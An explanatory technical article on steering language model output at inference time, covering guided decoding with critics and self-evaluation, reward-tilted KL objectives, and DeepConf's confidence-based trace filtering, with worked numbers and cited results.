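# Guided decoding with self-evaluation or critic models, compared with steering through hidden states

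## How a language model picks its next words, and two places to intervene

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time, computing at each step how likely every possible next piece is. Developers shape its behaviour mainly through training, which adjusts the network's billions of numbers, called weights. Sometimes a user wants behaviour that training did not produce, such as more careful reasoning or less abusive answers, but has neither the money nor the access to retrain the model.

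Two families of methods control a model's text as it is generated, without changing the model's weights. Guided decoding scores possible continuations and keeps or favours those that score best. The score can come from the model's own confidence or from a critic, a second model trained to judge unfinished text. Representation-based steering acts earlier, changing the vectors of numbers from which the model computes possible continuations so that different text becomes likely.

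### One token through the model

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 20,000 entries or more. The prefix is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, such as "The weather tomorrow will be". The model turns each token of the prefix into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for a given token at a given layer is a hidden state.

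*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that each component of a layer reads the current hidden state, computes an update, and adds it back to the state. Some components also read the states of earlier tokens. An engineer can steer the model by adding a vector to the hidden state in the same way, and every later layer then reads that vector along with the network's own updates.

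The last hidden state before the output is the pre-logit state, a name that follows Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*. Call it h. One linear map turns h into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

logits = W h + b

The matrix W has one row per token, so a token's logit is high when h points in roughly the direction of that token's row. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that add up to one:

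P(token i) = exp(logit i) / Σⱼ exp(logit j)

Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, and suppose that some intervention adds 2 to the logit of "uncertain".

| Token | Logit | Probability | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 2 | 67% | 2 | 42% |
| rainy | 1 | 24% | 1 | 16% |
| uncertain | 0 | 9% | 2 | 42% |

Adding 2 to a logit multiplies that token's weight by e², about 7.4, before the division. The other two tokens lose probability, but "sunny" stays 2.7 times as likely as "rainy". Adding 2 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

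The model then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats the process until it draws a special token that ends the text. Users can sharpen or flatten the distribution with the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "sunny" rises from 67% to 87%, and that of "uncertain" drops below 2%. Near temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

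### Beam search and best-of-N

Greedy decoding fixes each token without considering what text could follow it. Beam search reduces the risk of a bad early choice by keeping several prefixes. At each step it extends every prefix with every possible next token, scores the extensions and keeps the best K. Standard beam search uses the model's probability for the text so far as the score.

A sequence's probability is a poor measure of its quality. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods, recount that an exact search for the most probable translation often returned an empty sentence. They borrow the analogy of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable run of 100 flips is all heads, but a typical run is a near-even mix. Beam search can use other scores, though, so a guided method can keep the search and replace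 the score.

Best-of-N is simpler still. It samples N complete responses, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. The compute it needs grows in proportion to N. It works on models available only through a web service, because it needs only their finished text. Welleck and colleagues cite an experiment in which best-of-1,024 was competitive with a model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences.

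Best-of-N can only choose from text that the model proposes. If the three weather words were complete answers and "uncertain" scored highest, best-of-4 would return that word 31% of the time and best-of-16 would return it 78%. If the model gives an answer a one-in-a-million chance, 16 samples will almost never include it.

### Rewards for finished text, values for prefixes

The scorer in best-of-N is usually a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons between pairs of answers. It gives a number R(x, y) to a finished response y to a prompt x. This number is an imperfect substitute for human judgment, partly because the labels are noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two studies in which annotators agreed with each other on 68% and 72% of comparisons. Searching hard enough for high-scoring text will find text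 that scores highly for the wrong reasons. This is called reward over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the text gets worse by independent judgment.

A method that intervenes midway through a response has a further problem, because the reward exists only at the end. What it needs is a value: the average reward that the finished text would get if the model carried on from this prefix in its usual way. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, write this as

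V(x, prefix) = E[ R(x, y) ], with y a completion of the prefix by the unmodified model

If a correct solution scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a half-written solution that the model completes correctly three times in ten has a value of 0.3. The value of any prefix is also the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the probabilities of those tokens. A critic, or value function, is a model trained to predict this value.

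Labels for finished texts are enough to train a critic that scores partial ones. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) cut each finished text at every position and gave every resulting prefix the label of the whole text. Most of these labels are crude, since a good opening can precede a bad ending. But the errors average out over many texts, and Mudgal and colleagues proved, under regularity assumptions, that training on such labels moves the critic toward the true values if the texts come from the model it will guide.

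Reward models are easier to obtain than critics, which makes them an attractive substitute. But in *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) criticize many earlier guided methods for using classifiers that were not trained on incomplete text. In their example of how looking ahead can help, the task was to continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one" in a positive tone. The model's most likely next word was "bad", and the sentence then stayed negative. A search that used a critic to evaluate continuations a few tokens ahead chose "person" instead, and the sentence turned out positive.

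### What a controlled model should aim for

Maximising the reward alone is a bad goal. Korbak and colleagues show that its best solution is a model that writes one text, the highest-scoring one, and nothing else. This would be true even of a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. The standard remedy is to charge for departures from the original model, measured by the KL divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

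Here p is the unmodified model's distribution over complete responses and q is the controlled one. To estimate it, draw texts from the controlled model, work out how many times more probable each has become, and average the logarithms. The result is zero if the control changed nothing, and large if the controlled model keeps writing what the original would almost never write. The objective is then to choose q so as to maximise

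E[ R(x, y) ] − λ KL(q ‖ p)

where the expectation is over texts from q, and λ, a positive number, sets the price of drifting. The penalty preserves the fluency and variety of the original. It also gives some protection against over-optimisation, since text that exploits a flaw in the reward model is often text that the original model finds improbable.

This objective has an exact solution, which most reward-based control tries to approach in one way or another:

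q(y | x) = p(y | x) exp( R(x, y) / λ ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists had derived it by 2007. Language-model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

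The weather words illustrate the trade-off if each is treated as a complete answer, with a reward of 2 for "uncertain", 0 for the others, and λ = 1. The unmodified model has an average reward of 0.18 and no penalty, so it scores 0.18. A model that always answers "uncertain" has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.41, so it scores −0.41. The reward-tilted target answers "uncertain" 42% of the time, as in the table, because multiplying a probability by e² is the same operation as adding 2 to its logit. Its average reward is 0.84 and its penalty is 0.39, which gives the highest possible score, 0.45. With λ = 2 the share of "uncertain" falls to 21%, and with λ = 0.5 it rises to 84%. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that a very large λ gives back the unmodified model, while a λ near zero gives plain reward maximisation over the texts that the model can produce.

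We can compute the target by hand when there are three possible answers, but nobody can compute it for real text, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 20,000 tokens allows about 10⁴³⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Writing the text token by token does not avoid the sum, because drawing the next token from the target requires multiplying its ordinary probability by the average of exp(R/λ) over all the ways the text could continue.

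Every practical method therefore approximates the target distribution. One can draw responses from the original model and discard most of them, keeping high-reward ones more often, but Yang and Klein warn that this may be highly inefficient. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 8,192 responses per prompt and reweights them by their exponentiated rewards, which is hardly practical outside a study. A critic estimates the average over continuations with less compute. Best-of-N also moves outputs toward the target, and they diverge from the original model slowly as N grows. The KL divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,024.

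Korbak and colleagues distinguish defining the target from sampling from it. This distinction helps in interpreting any experiment on control, because either step can fail separately. A method may sample close to its target and still produce bad text because the reward was wrong, or it may have an excellent reward but sample far from the target.

### Candidates or hidden states

Guided decoding intervenes after the model has proposed candidates for what comes next. A candidate is a possible token, sentence, reasoning step or whole answer that the method has not yet accepted. If the candidates are tokens, the method usually adds a score to their logits. If they are longer, it usually ranks them and keeps the best. Neither approach changes the model's weights or hidden states.

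Representation-based steering intervenes before the proposals exist. In the version that Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use, the method adds a steering vector u to the pre-logit state, and the next-token probabilities become

softmax( W(h + u) + b )

An edit at this last point amounts to a shift in the logits. An edit at an earlier layer passes through all the remaining layers first, so its effect is harder to predict. The vector may be the same for every prompt, or the method may compute a new one during generation. Entesari and colleagues note that steering vectors cannot, in general, reproduce the reward-tilted target exactly, and that large ones can degrade the text by pushing hidden states away from any the model produces naturally. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) survey the wider field of such interventions in *Taxonomy,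 Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, but exclude decoding-based methods.

Both approaches date from the time of GPT-2, a small model by present standards. *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), by Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), changed activations. Before each new token, it took several gradient steps on the model's stored activations to raise a small classifier's score for the desired topic or tone, with a KL term to keep the text fluent. *GeDi*, by Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), instead reweighted tokens by comparing each one's probability in a smaller model under the desired label and under its opposite. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 3.116 for PPLM. FUDGE, by Yang and Klein, also reweighted tokens, using a classifier that predicted from the prefix whether the finished text would have the desired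 property. In a test of completing 154 Shakespearean couplets with correct metre and rhyme, FUDGE succeeded in 44% of cases and PPLM in none. Yang and Klein suspected that the relevant information was hard to extract from the last hidden layer, which PPLM's classifiers used as input.

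## Self-evaluation guided beam search: the model grades its own steps

Language models often do better on a hard problem if they write out intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. But one early mistake can spoil every step after it. A common remedy is majority voting, or self-consistency, which means sampling many complete chains and returning the most frequent final answer. However, the model has to finish every chain, including those that went wrong in the first line.

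Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, tried to catch such mistakes while the model was still writing. The model that writes the steps also grades them, so the method needs no reward model or trained critic. A beam search favours the chains with good grades.

### How the search grades and selects steps

The search proceeds by reasoning steps. A step is roughly a sentence in ordinary chain-of-thought text, and a line of code in program-aided reasoning (PAL), where the model writes a Python program and an interpreter computes the answer. The search holds k partial chains, or beams, and the model samples n possible next steps for each, which gives nk candidates. With Codex, an OpenAI code model, Xie and colleagues used k = 5 and n = 16, so the search compared up to 80 candidates at every step, for at most 16 steps.

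The method grades a candidate step by prompting the same model with the question, the chain so far and the step, to choose whether the step is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The confidence C is the probability that the model assigns to the token "A".

The prompt starts with a few worked examples of grading. In one, each CD costs $7 and shipping adds $4 to the whole order, but the solution adds $4 to the price of every CD. The example marks this step (B), then gives the reason. It still marks the last line (A), though that line only repeats the wrong result.

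Because C is a probability, two steps that would both get an (A) can still rank differently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found a similar benefit when a language model graded complete answers to provide a training signal. Ratings from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts in all eight of their settings. In five of the eight, verdicts were most accurate when the grader gave them before its reasons, as in Xie's prompts.

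Unlike the value of a prefix, C only concerns whether the latest step is right, so a true but useless step can get a high C.

The score of a chain combines C with P, the probability that the model assigned to the step when writing it:

E(s¹ … sᵀ) = ∏ₜ P(sᵗ)^λ · C(sᵗ)^(1−λ)

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the earlier λ, which was the penalty for drifting. Xie and colleagues used λ = 0.5 on every dataset, so each factor is the geometric mean of P and C. Suppose one candidate has P = 0.6 and C = 0.2, and another has P = 0.3 and C = 0.9. The first scores √(0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.35. The second scores higher, at √(0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.52, even though the model was only half as likely to write it.

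With equal weights, the score ranks chains by the product of P and C. The reward-tilted target from the previous section would rank them the same way if the reward were log C and the penalty for drifting from the model had a weight of 1. But the search also draws its candidates from the model, so P counts twice. A more probable step is more likely to become a candidate, and it also gets a higher score.

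The last operation chooses which k candidates survive. Xie and colleagues draw them without replacement, with probabilities proportional to exp(E/τ), where τ is a temperature, instead of keeping the top k. If the search had to keep one of the two candidates above, it would pick the better one 59% of the time at τ = 0.5 and 80% of the time at τ = 0.125. As τ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary beam search.

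In the experiments, τ halved after every step. Some decay is useful because E is a product of numbers below one, so as chains get longer, their scores and the differences between them shrink toward zero. At a fixed temperature, the late choices would become almost random.

Xie and colleagues also bound the error that comes from choosing among nk candidates rather than all possible chains. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(nk), but it is loose. With 80 candidates and τ = 0.5, it still allows a chain's selection probability to differ from its ideal value by up to about 0.68.

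For a single answer, the researchers set τ to zero and took the best chain. To combine several chains, they ran up to ten randomised searches and took a majority vote over the final beams.

### Accuracy and cost

The main test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 word problems in school arithmetic. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and CommonsenseQA contains questions about everyday knowledge. In the results below, the token counts for the guided search include the extra text the model reads to grade its steps.

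| Model and test | Without grading | Tokens | With grading | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GSM8K, one chain | 72.0% | 0.3k | 80.2% | 27.7k |
| Codex, GSM8K, several chains | 80.4% | 7.4k | 85.5% | 550k |
| Codex, StrategyQA, one chain | 73.2% | 0.06k | 77.2% | 11.6k |
| Llama-2 13B, GSM8K, several chains | 41.8% | 13.9k | 46.1% | 12.6k |
| Llama-2 13B, StrategyQA, several chains | 71.0% | 2.7k | 70.6% | 2.6k |
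| Llama-2 13B, CommonsenseQA, several chains | 74.4% | 1.2k | 74.0% | 1.2k |

With one chain, the guided search gained 8 points and reached 80.2% using 27,700 tokens, while majority voting reached 80.4% with 7,400. The guided search scored higher with several chains, but it used about 550,000 tokens, 74 times as many as voting, and the Codex comparison doesn't show how well voting would have done with that many. On TabMWP, a set of problems about tables, voting over sampled programs scored slightly higher than the guided search, 81.8% to 80.9%, while using fewer tokens.

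The experiment with Llama-2, an open model from Meta, is fairer because it matches the compute budgets. Xie and colleagues cut the search down to two samples per beam and three or four beams, and it still beat voting on all five arithmetic tests, by 0.8 to 5.9 points. On the two commonsense tests it was 0.4 points behind. This is the paper's best evidence that step-by-step grading can be worth the extra computation, though only for arithmetic.

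With Codex on GSM8K, searching with the model's ordinary probabilities (P) accounts for about 5 of the 8 points gained over plain PAL, and adding self-evaluation (C) accounts for the other 3. Plain PAL scored 72.0%, a search using only P reached 77.1%, and one using both P and C reached 80.2%. A search using only C reached 74.5%, less than P alone. (The paper's discussion of this test attaches λ to C, the reverse of its main formula, so it is safer to compare these results by component than by λ value.)

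A stronger model also worked better than an elaborate search. In spring 2023, GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K with plain chain-of-thought, well above Codex's score with 550,000 tokens of guided search.

### Where the method runs out

Search can only help if the candidates differ. On a test of counting objects, plain PAL scored 96.7% and the guided search scored 96.8%. On a test of sports knowledge, accuracy went from 98.5% to 98.4%. Xie and colleagues attribute such results to low diversity. A confident model may write much the same step sixteen times, and if that step is wrong, the search can't correct it. A higher sampling temperature makes the steps more varied, but it generally lowered the accuracy of a single chain and helped only when several chains could vote.

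The gain was also larger for longer chains. On GSM8K it was 5.5 points for problems with fewer than seven steps and 9.8 points for those with nine or more. On StrategyQA it was 0.3 points for the shortest chains and 3.4 for the longest. Errors have little opportunity to accumulate in short chains, so stepwise grading has less to prevent. Commonsense chains are usually short, which is one likely reason for the Llama-2 results.

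Another reason is that the grades were less informative there. On arithmetic, C was clearly higher for chains with right answers than for chains with wrong ones, but on commonsense questions the difference was negligible. Most of the low-scoring StrategyQA chains still ended in the right answer. C separated right answers from wrong ones better than P in both domains, but neither separated them well on commonsense questions.

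Plausible mistakes are especially hard to catch. One StrategyQA question is whether Freya is a combination of Athena and Aphrodite. The expected answer is yes, because Freya was a goddess of both war and love. In one chain, the model noted that Freya is Norse and the other two are Greek, and concluded that the answer is no. The chain's facts are true and its wording is coherent, and the model graded it highly. The model also gave low grades to a correct program about lengths of yarn because its variable names were imperfect. Phrases such as "it seems" tended to lower C whether or not the step was right.

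The method also needs access to token probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-4 at the time. Xie and colleagues tried a substitute on a few examples, asking GPT-4 for a yes-or-no verdict three times and averaging the results. In one example, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times Grace's weight, but a program added the 2 pounds instead of subtracting them. Compared with Codex, GPT-4 gave the faulty line a lower grade and the sound line after it a higher one. This suggests that stronger models locate errors better, although a few examples cannot show how much using them as graders would improve the search.

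### Later tests

Two later papers reran the method, under the name Guided Decoding, as a baseline for their own new methods, so there was no strong incentive to tune it. Both used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

*φ-Decoding* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested self-evaluation guided beam search on six reasoning benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy rose from 44.9% to 53.8%, using about 49 times the compute of a single chain. Most of the gain came from three multiple-choice tests. The largest increase was on a set of science questions, from 58.9% to 81.7%, but the three other baseline search methods also reached about 80% or more on that set, so self-evaluation probably explains little of the gain there. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 31.2%. With Mistral-7B, the average rose from 40.7%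 to 42.6%, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 12.2% to 10.8%. The comparison did not include majority voting, which was the strongest low-compute alternative in 2023.

Xu and colleagues also tested a version of their method without self-grading, which selected steps by the model's uncertainty alone. On Llama, this version averaged 56.6%, higher than self-evaluation, with about a fifth of the compute. On Mistral, it averaged 41.5%, about a point lower than self-evaluation.

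The results were weaker on factual questions. *Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) measured F1, the word overlap between an answer and a reference. Guided decoding averaged 34.7 with Llama-3.1-8B and 45.8 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 34.6 and 45.1 for plain chain-of-thought. Grading individual steps helps little when every step follows sensibly from a misreading of the question. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many yards a football player scored in the first half, and the passage mentions 148 rushing yards and a scoring run of 61 yards. The guided search produced an orderly chain of steps that ended in 148, but the reference answer is 61.

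#### Noisy grades and wide beams

One would expect a wider search to be better, or at worst wasteful. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, explain why a noisy grade can make it harmful. Suppose that each candidate's score is its true quality plus random noise of size σ, and that one right candidate exceeds n − 1 wrong ones in true quality by Δ. The luckiest wrong candidate gets a boost of about σ√(2 log(n − 1)), which grows with n. The right candidate gets no such boost on average, because there is only one of it. Setting the boost equal to Δ gives a limit on the number of candidates:

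n̂ = 1 + exp( Δ² / 2σ² )

With more than n̂ candidates, the best wrong score is expected to exceed the right one. This limit is below three candidates if Δ equals σ, and about eight if Δ is twice σ. Comparing 80 candidates, as Xie and colleagues did with Codex, would require a Δ of almost three times σ. These limits assume the worst case, since several candidates are often right and a beam search keeps more than one.

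Dalal and colleagues then ran step-level beam search on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, scoring steps by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. Widening the beam to four made no difference for Qwen2.5-7B but lowered accuracy by 3.9 points for Mistral-7B and 5.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. The same search raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points when a trained critic scored the steps instead.

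The formula alone does not fully explain the losses. If the noise is equal for all candidates and Δ is positive, the top-scoring candidate is still more likely to be right than one picked at random. That the search did worse than a single sample suggests that perplexity scoring sometimes systematically ranked wrong steps above right ones. It is also unclear how far the result applies to self-evaluation, which Dalal and colleagues did not test. Searching by probability alone had helped Codex on GSM8K, and C separated right from wrong chains better than probability did.

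Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, had earlier estimated that tree search clearly beat reranking complete answers only if the grader was right at least 90% of the time. They tested this on mathematics and on translating questions into database queries. The language models of that time were not accurate enough, and with them as graders, tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower than the simpler methods and brought negligible gains.

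#### Better graders, or no grader

A separate model trained for grading might do better than a model that grades itself. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that it is odd for a model to know where it went wrong but not write the correct answer to begin with. They tested ten models trained as judges in step-level beam search for mathematics and code. On their scale, 0 means no improvement over greedy decoding and 1 means a perfect choice among the available candidates. The best judge, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.138, and the best trained step critic scored 0.195. The five judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between −0.100 and 0.046. A model of that size with no training as a judge is unlikely to do much better when it grades its own steps.

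Zhang and colleagues report more encouraging results for open-ended medical and scientific questions. A prompted judge improved answers through best-of-N, revision and beam search, though the gains varied by strategy. However, unlike a model that grades its own steps, the judge had a list of criteria written for each question, such as the points a good answer should cover.

Another option is to skip the grading and use that compute to write more steps. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) scores each partial solution by dividing its number of steps by its probability under the model, and always extends the one with the lowest score. The model already computes these probabilities as it generates the text, so the search needs no separate grading queries. If the sampled tree contains a complete four-step solution to which the model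 assigns probability 0.1, the search is guaranteed to finish after extending at most 40 partial solutions, though the solution it finds may be wrong.

In a comparison using four different models and a fixed budget of queries, a search that used only probabilities was at least as accurate as searches in which the model evaluates its own partial solutions. This held for stacking blocks, logical deduction and sorting lists.

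Other researchers have kept the stepwise beam search but scored the steps differently. *Stepwise Informativeness Search for Efficient and Effective LLM Reasoning* (2025) selects steps by how informative they are. *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) applies the search to models that write a long private chain of thought before answering, and treats each passage between blank lines as a step. One of its scorers is a small network that takes the hidden states of all the steps so far as input. It is trained on chains labelled by whether their final answers were correct, so it estimates whether a chain will end in a correct answer, which the question about option A did not measure.

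## Deep Think with Confidence: token probabilities as the grade

A model's token probabilities can also serve as a grade, without the compute-heavy grading prompts of self-evaluation guided beam search. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepConf, a method that uses these probabilities to improve majority voting.

Deep Think with Confidence tests its method on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, or trace, before each answer. Voting over such traces takes a lot of compute. For example, the small open model DeepSeek-8B used 401 million tokens to write 512 traces for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition. That is about 26,000 tokens per trace. A plain vote also gives a muddled trace as much weight as a sound one.

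### From token probabilities to a score for the trace

DeepConf first gives every position i in a trace a token confidence:

Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j), for j = 1 to k

Pᵢ(j) is the probability of the j-th most likely next token, and k is 20. A high score indicates a sharply peaked distribution, because improbable tokens raise the score, and when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, the other 19 become very improbable. With k = 3, the three weather words from earlier (67%, 24% and 9%) score 1.41. At temperature 0.5, the score rises to 2.14. Three equal probabilities would score 1.10, the lowest possible value.

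*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the score does not depend on which token the model draws. If it drew "uncertain", at 9%, the score would still be 1.41, whereas the step probability P in guided beam search would fall. The formula also relies on the top k tokens holding most of the probability. A model that spread its probability evenly over 20,000 tokens would score 9.9, while one that put 99% on a single token and divided the rest among the next 19 would score only 7.2. Models rarely produce distributions as flat as the first.

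The simplest score for a whole trace is the average of its token confidences, but an average can hide a local breakdown. DeepConf therefore also computes a group confidence, the average over a sliding window G of the most recent n tokens:

C_G = (1/n) Σ Cₜ, for the tokens t in G

Suppose confidence is 12 throughout a trace of 26,000 tokens, except for a stretch of 2,048 tokens where it drops to 6. The average over the trace falls only to 11.5. With groups of n = 2,048 tokens, the setting in the main experiments, the lowest group confidence falls to 6. Fu and colleagues score traces by this lowest value, the mean of the lowest 10% of groups, or tail confidence, which is the average over the last 2,048 tokens.

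### Filtering, voting and stopping early

If all the traces are complete, DeepConf keeps the most confident 10% or 90% of them. It then adds up the confidence behind each answer a and returns the answer with the largest total:

V(a) = Σ C(t), over the retained traces t that end in a

Filtering out low-confidence traces matters much more than weighting votes by confidence. Suppose 60 traces reach a wrong answer with confidence 11, and 40 reach the right one with confidence 12. The wrong answer wins the weighted vote, 660 to 480. If DeepConf keeps only the ten most confident traces, the right answer wins because all ten reached it.

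The other version saves tokens by stopping weak traces early. For each problem, the model first writes 16 complete traces, and DeepConf uses each trace's lowest group confidence to set a threshold. The strict setting keeps the top 10%, so the threshold depends on only the best one or two traces. The lenient setting keeps the top 90%. The model then writes more traces, and DeepConf stops any trace whose group confidence drops below the threshold. The final filter would have discarded that trace, since a trace's lowest group confidence can't rise as the trace grows. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote, or after 512 traces.

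### Results on AIME

The table compares early stopping with a majority vote over 512 complete traces. The percentages in brackets show how many tokens each setting saved.

| Model and test | Majority vote | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% (78%) | 86.7% (59%) |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 86.4% (69%) | 81.4% (41%) |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 84.8% | 89.5% (67%) | 86.4% (56%) |
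| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% (53%) | 80.2% (34%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 96.7% | 97.0% (80%) | 96.7% (55%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% (85%) | 97.0% (56%) |

Much of the saving comes from ending the vote once the traces agree, which has little to do with confidence, and a plain majority vote could do the same. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the plain vote used 200 million tokens. Cutting off weak traces at the strict threshold reduced this to 140 million, and ending the vote at 95% agreement reduced it further to 66 million. At the lenient threshold, cutting off traces saved only 6 million tokens, and the agreement rule saved another 106 million.

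In the paper's best-known result, GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.9% on AIME 2025 when DeepConf kept the 10% of complete traces with the highest tail confidence. Plain voting scored 97.0%. The 2.9-point gain is less than the value of one problem, 3.3 points. Fu and colleagues averaged 64 runs, but each run drew its traces from the same pool for the same 30 problems. On another competition, HMMT 2025, the same filter lowered the model's score from 92.9% to 88.9%.

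Plain voting averaged 83.0% over 23 pairs of models and tests. Weighting votes by tail confidence gave 83.2%, and keeping only the top 10% of traces gave 84.5%. Filtering by confidence in the first tenth of each trace lowered accuracy to 81.9%, probably because the opening mostly restates the problem and explores approaches.

Strict filtering can also lower accuracy. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, keeping the top 10% of traces by tail confidence lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 75.7%. On some problems the most confident traces share a wrong answer, and the filter removes the traces that would have outvoted them. With the lowest group confidence as the score, strict filtering raised accuracy in 12 of 20 settings and lowered it in 8, with an average gain of 1.2 points.

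Later comparisons broadly support the gain from filtering. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) introduces a rival method that uses changes in confidence over a trace. It beat majority voting by 5.4% on average and DeepConf with the strict tail filter by 1.7%, so DeepConf with that filter beat voting by about 3.7%. The rival beat DeepConf's whole-trace average by 4.8%, so that version beat voting by only 0.6%. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) also found the most useful signal near the end of a trace. They trained a small network on sequences of token confidences, and its scores improved voting more than tail confidence did. Unlike DeepConf, the network needs labelled answers for training.

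The gain nearly disappeared when a web agent used DeepConf to choose its actions. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), the best version completed 43.8% of tasks on one benchmark, compared with 43.2% for majority voting.

### Calibration and ranking

DeepConf assumes that more confident traces are right more often. This can be true even if a model is badly overconfident, because calibration and ranking are different properties.

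A model is calibrated if its answers with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

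Suppose that two scorers grade the same four candidates:

| Candidate | Correct? | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 99% | 50% |
| B | yes | 97% | 50% |
| C | no | 95% | 50% |
| D | no | 93% | 50% |

Scorer 1 has an average confidence of 96%, but only half the candidates are right, so it is overconfident by 46 points. However, it ranks every right candidate above every wrong one, so choosing the candidate it scores highest always gives a right answer. Scorer 2 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help in choosing between candidates.

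DeepConf mainly needs its confidence scores to rank traces correctly, because it compares traces for the same problem and sets its threshold from those traces. Calibration matters if a method uses a fixed threshold. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examined a rule that ends a trace when the confidence in a trial answer exceeds 0.95. Across 25 pairs of models and benchmarks, the answer at that point was wrong 44% of the time on average, and up to 69% of the time on AIME. A score of 0.95 therefore did not mean a 95% chance of being right, although some of these traces would have ended in a wrong answer anyway.

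The score also has to rank correct answers above wrong ones within a single problem. A score that is high on easy problems and low on hard ones can show when to ask for help, yet be useless for choosing among ten answers to the same problem. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues therefore computed AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026). They also cite earlier work in which the best-calibrated score improved voting the least.

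Their experiment compared several kinds of confidence on the same problems. One is DeepConf's tail confidence. Another, P(True), prompts the model to judge its finished answer and reads the probability of the token "True", much like the multiple-choice grade in guided beam search. A third asks the model to state a number from 0 to 100. The results for AIME 2025 were:

| Model | Tail confidence | P(True) | Stated number | Prefix consistency |
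|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Ministral3-14B | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

None of the three confidence scores is best for every model. Tail confidence scored below 0.5 for Ministral on all four benchmarks, so a strict filter would tend to keep the wrong traces. It was also weak on olympiad-level science problems, ranging from 0.35 to 0.58 across the five models. A good confidence score would help voting most on such problems, because the right answer is often in the minority.

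The last column shows prefix consistency, Iwase and colleagues' own method, which uses no confidence score. It cuts each trace at 75% of its length, has the model write the ending again and checks whether it reaches the same answer. On the science problems, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC in 15 of 20 settings.

### Overconfidence in stated judgments

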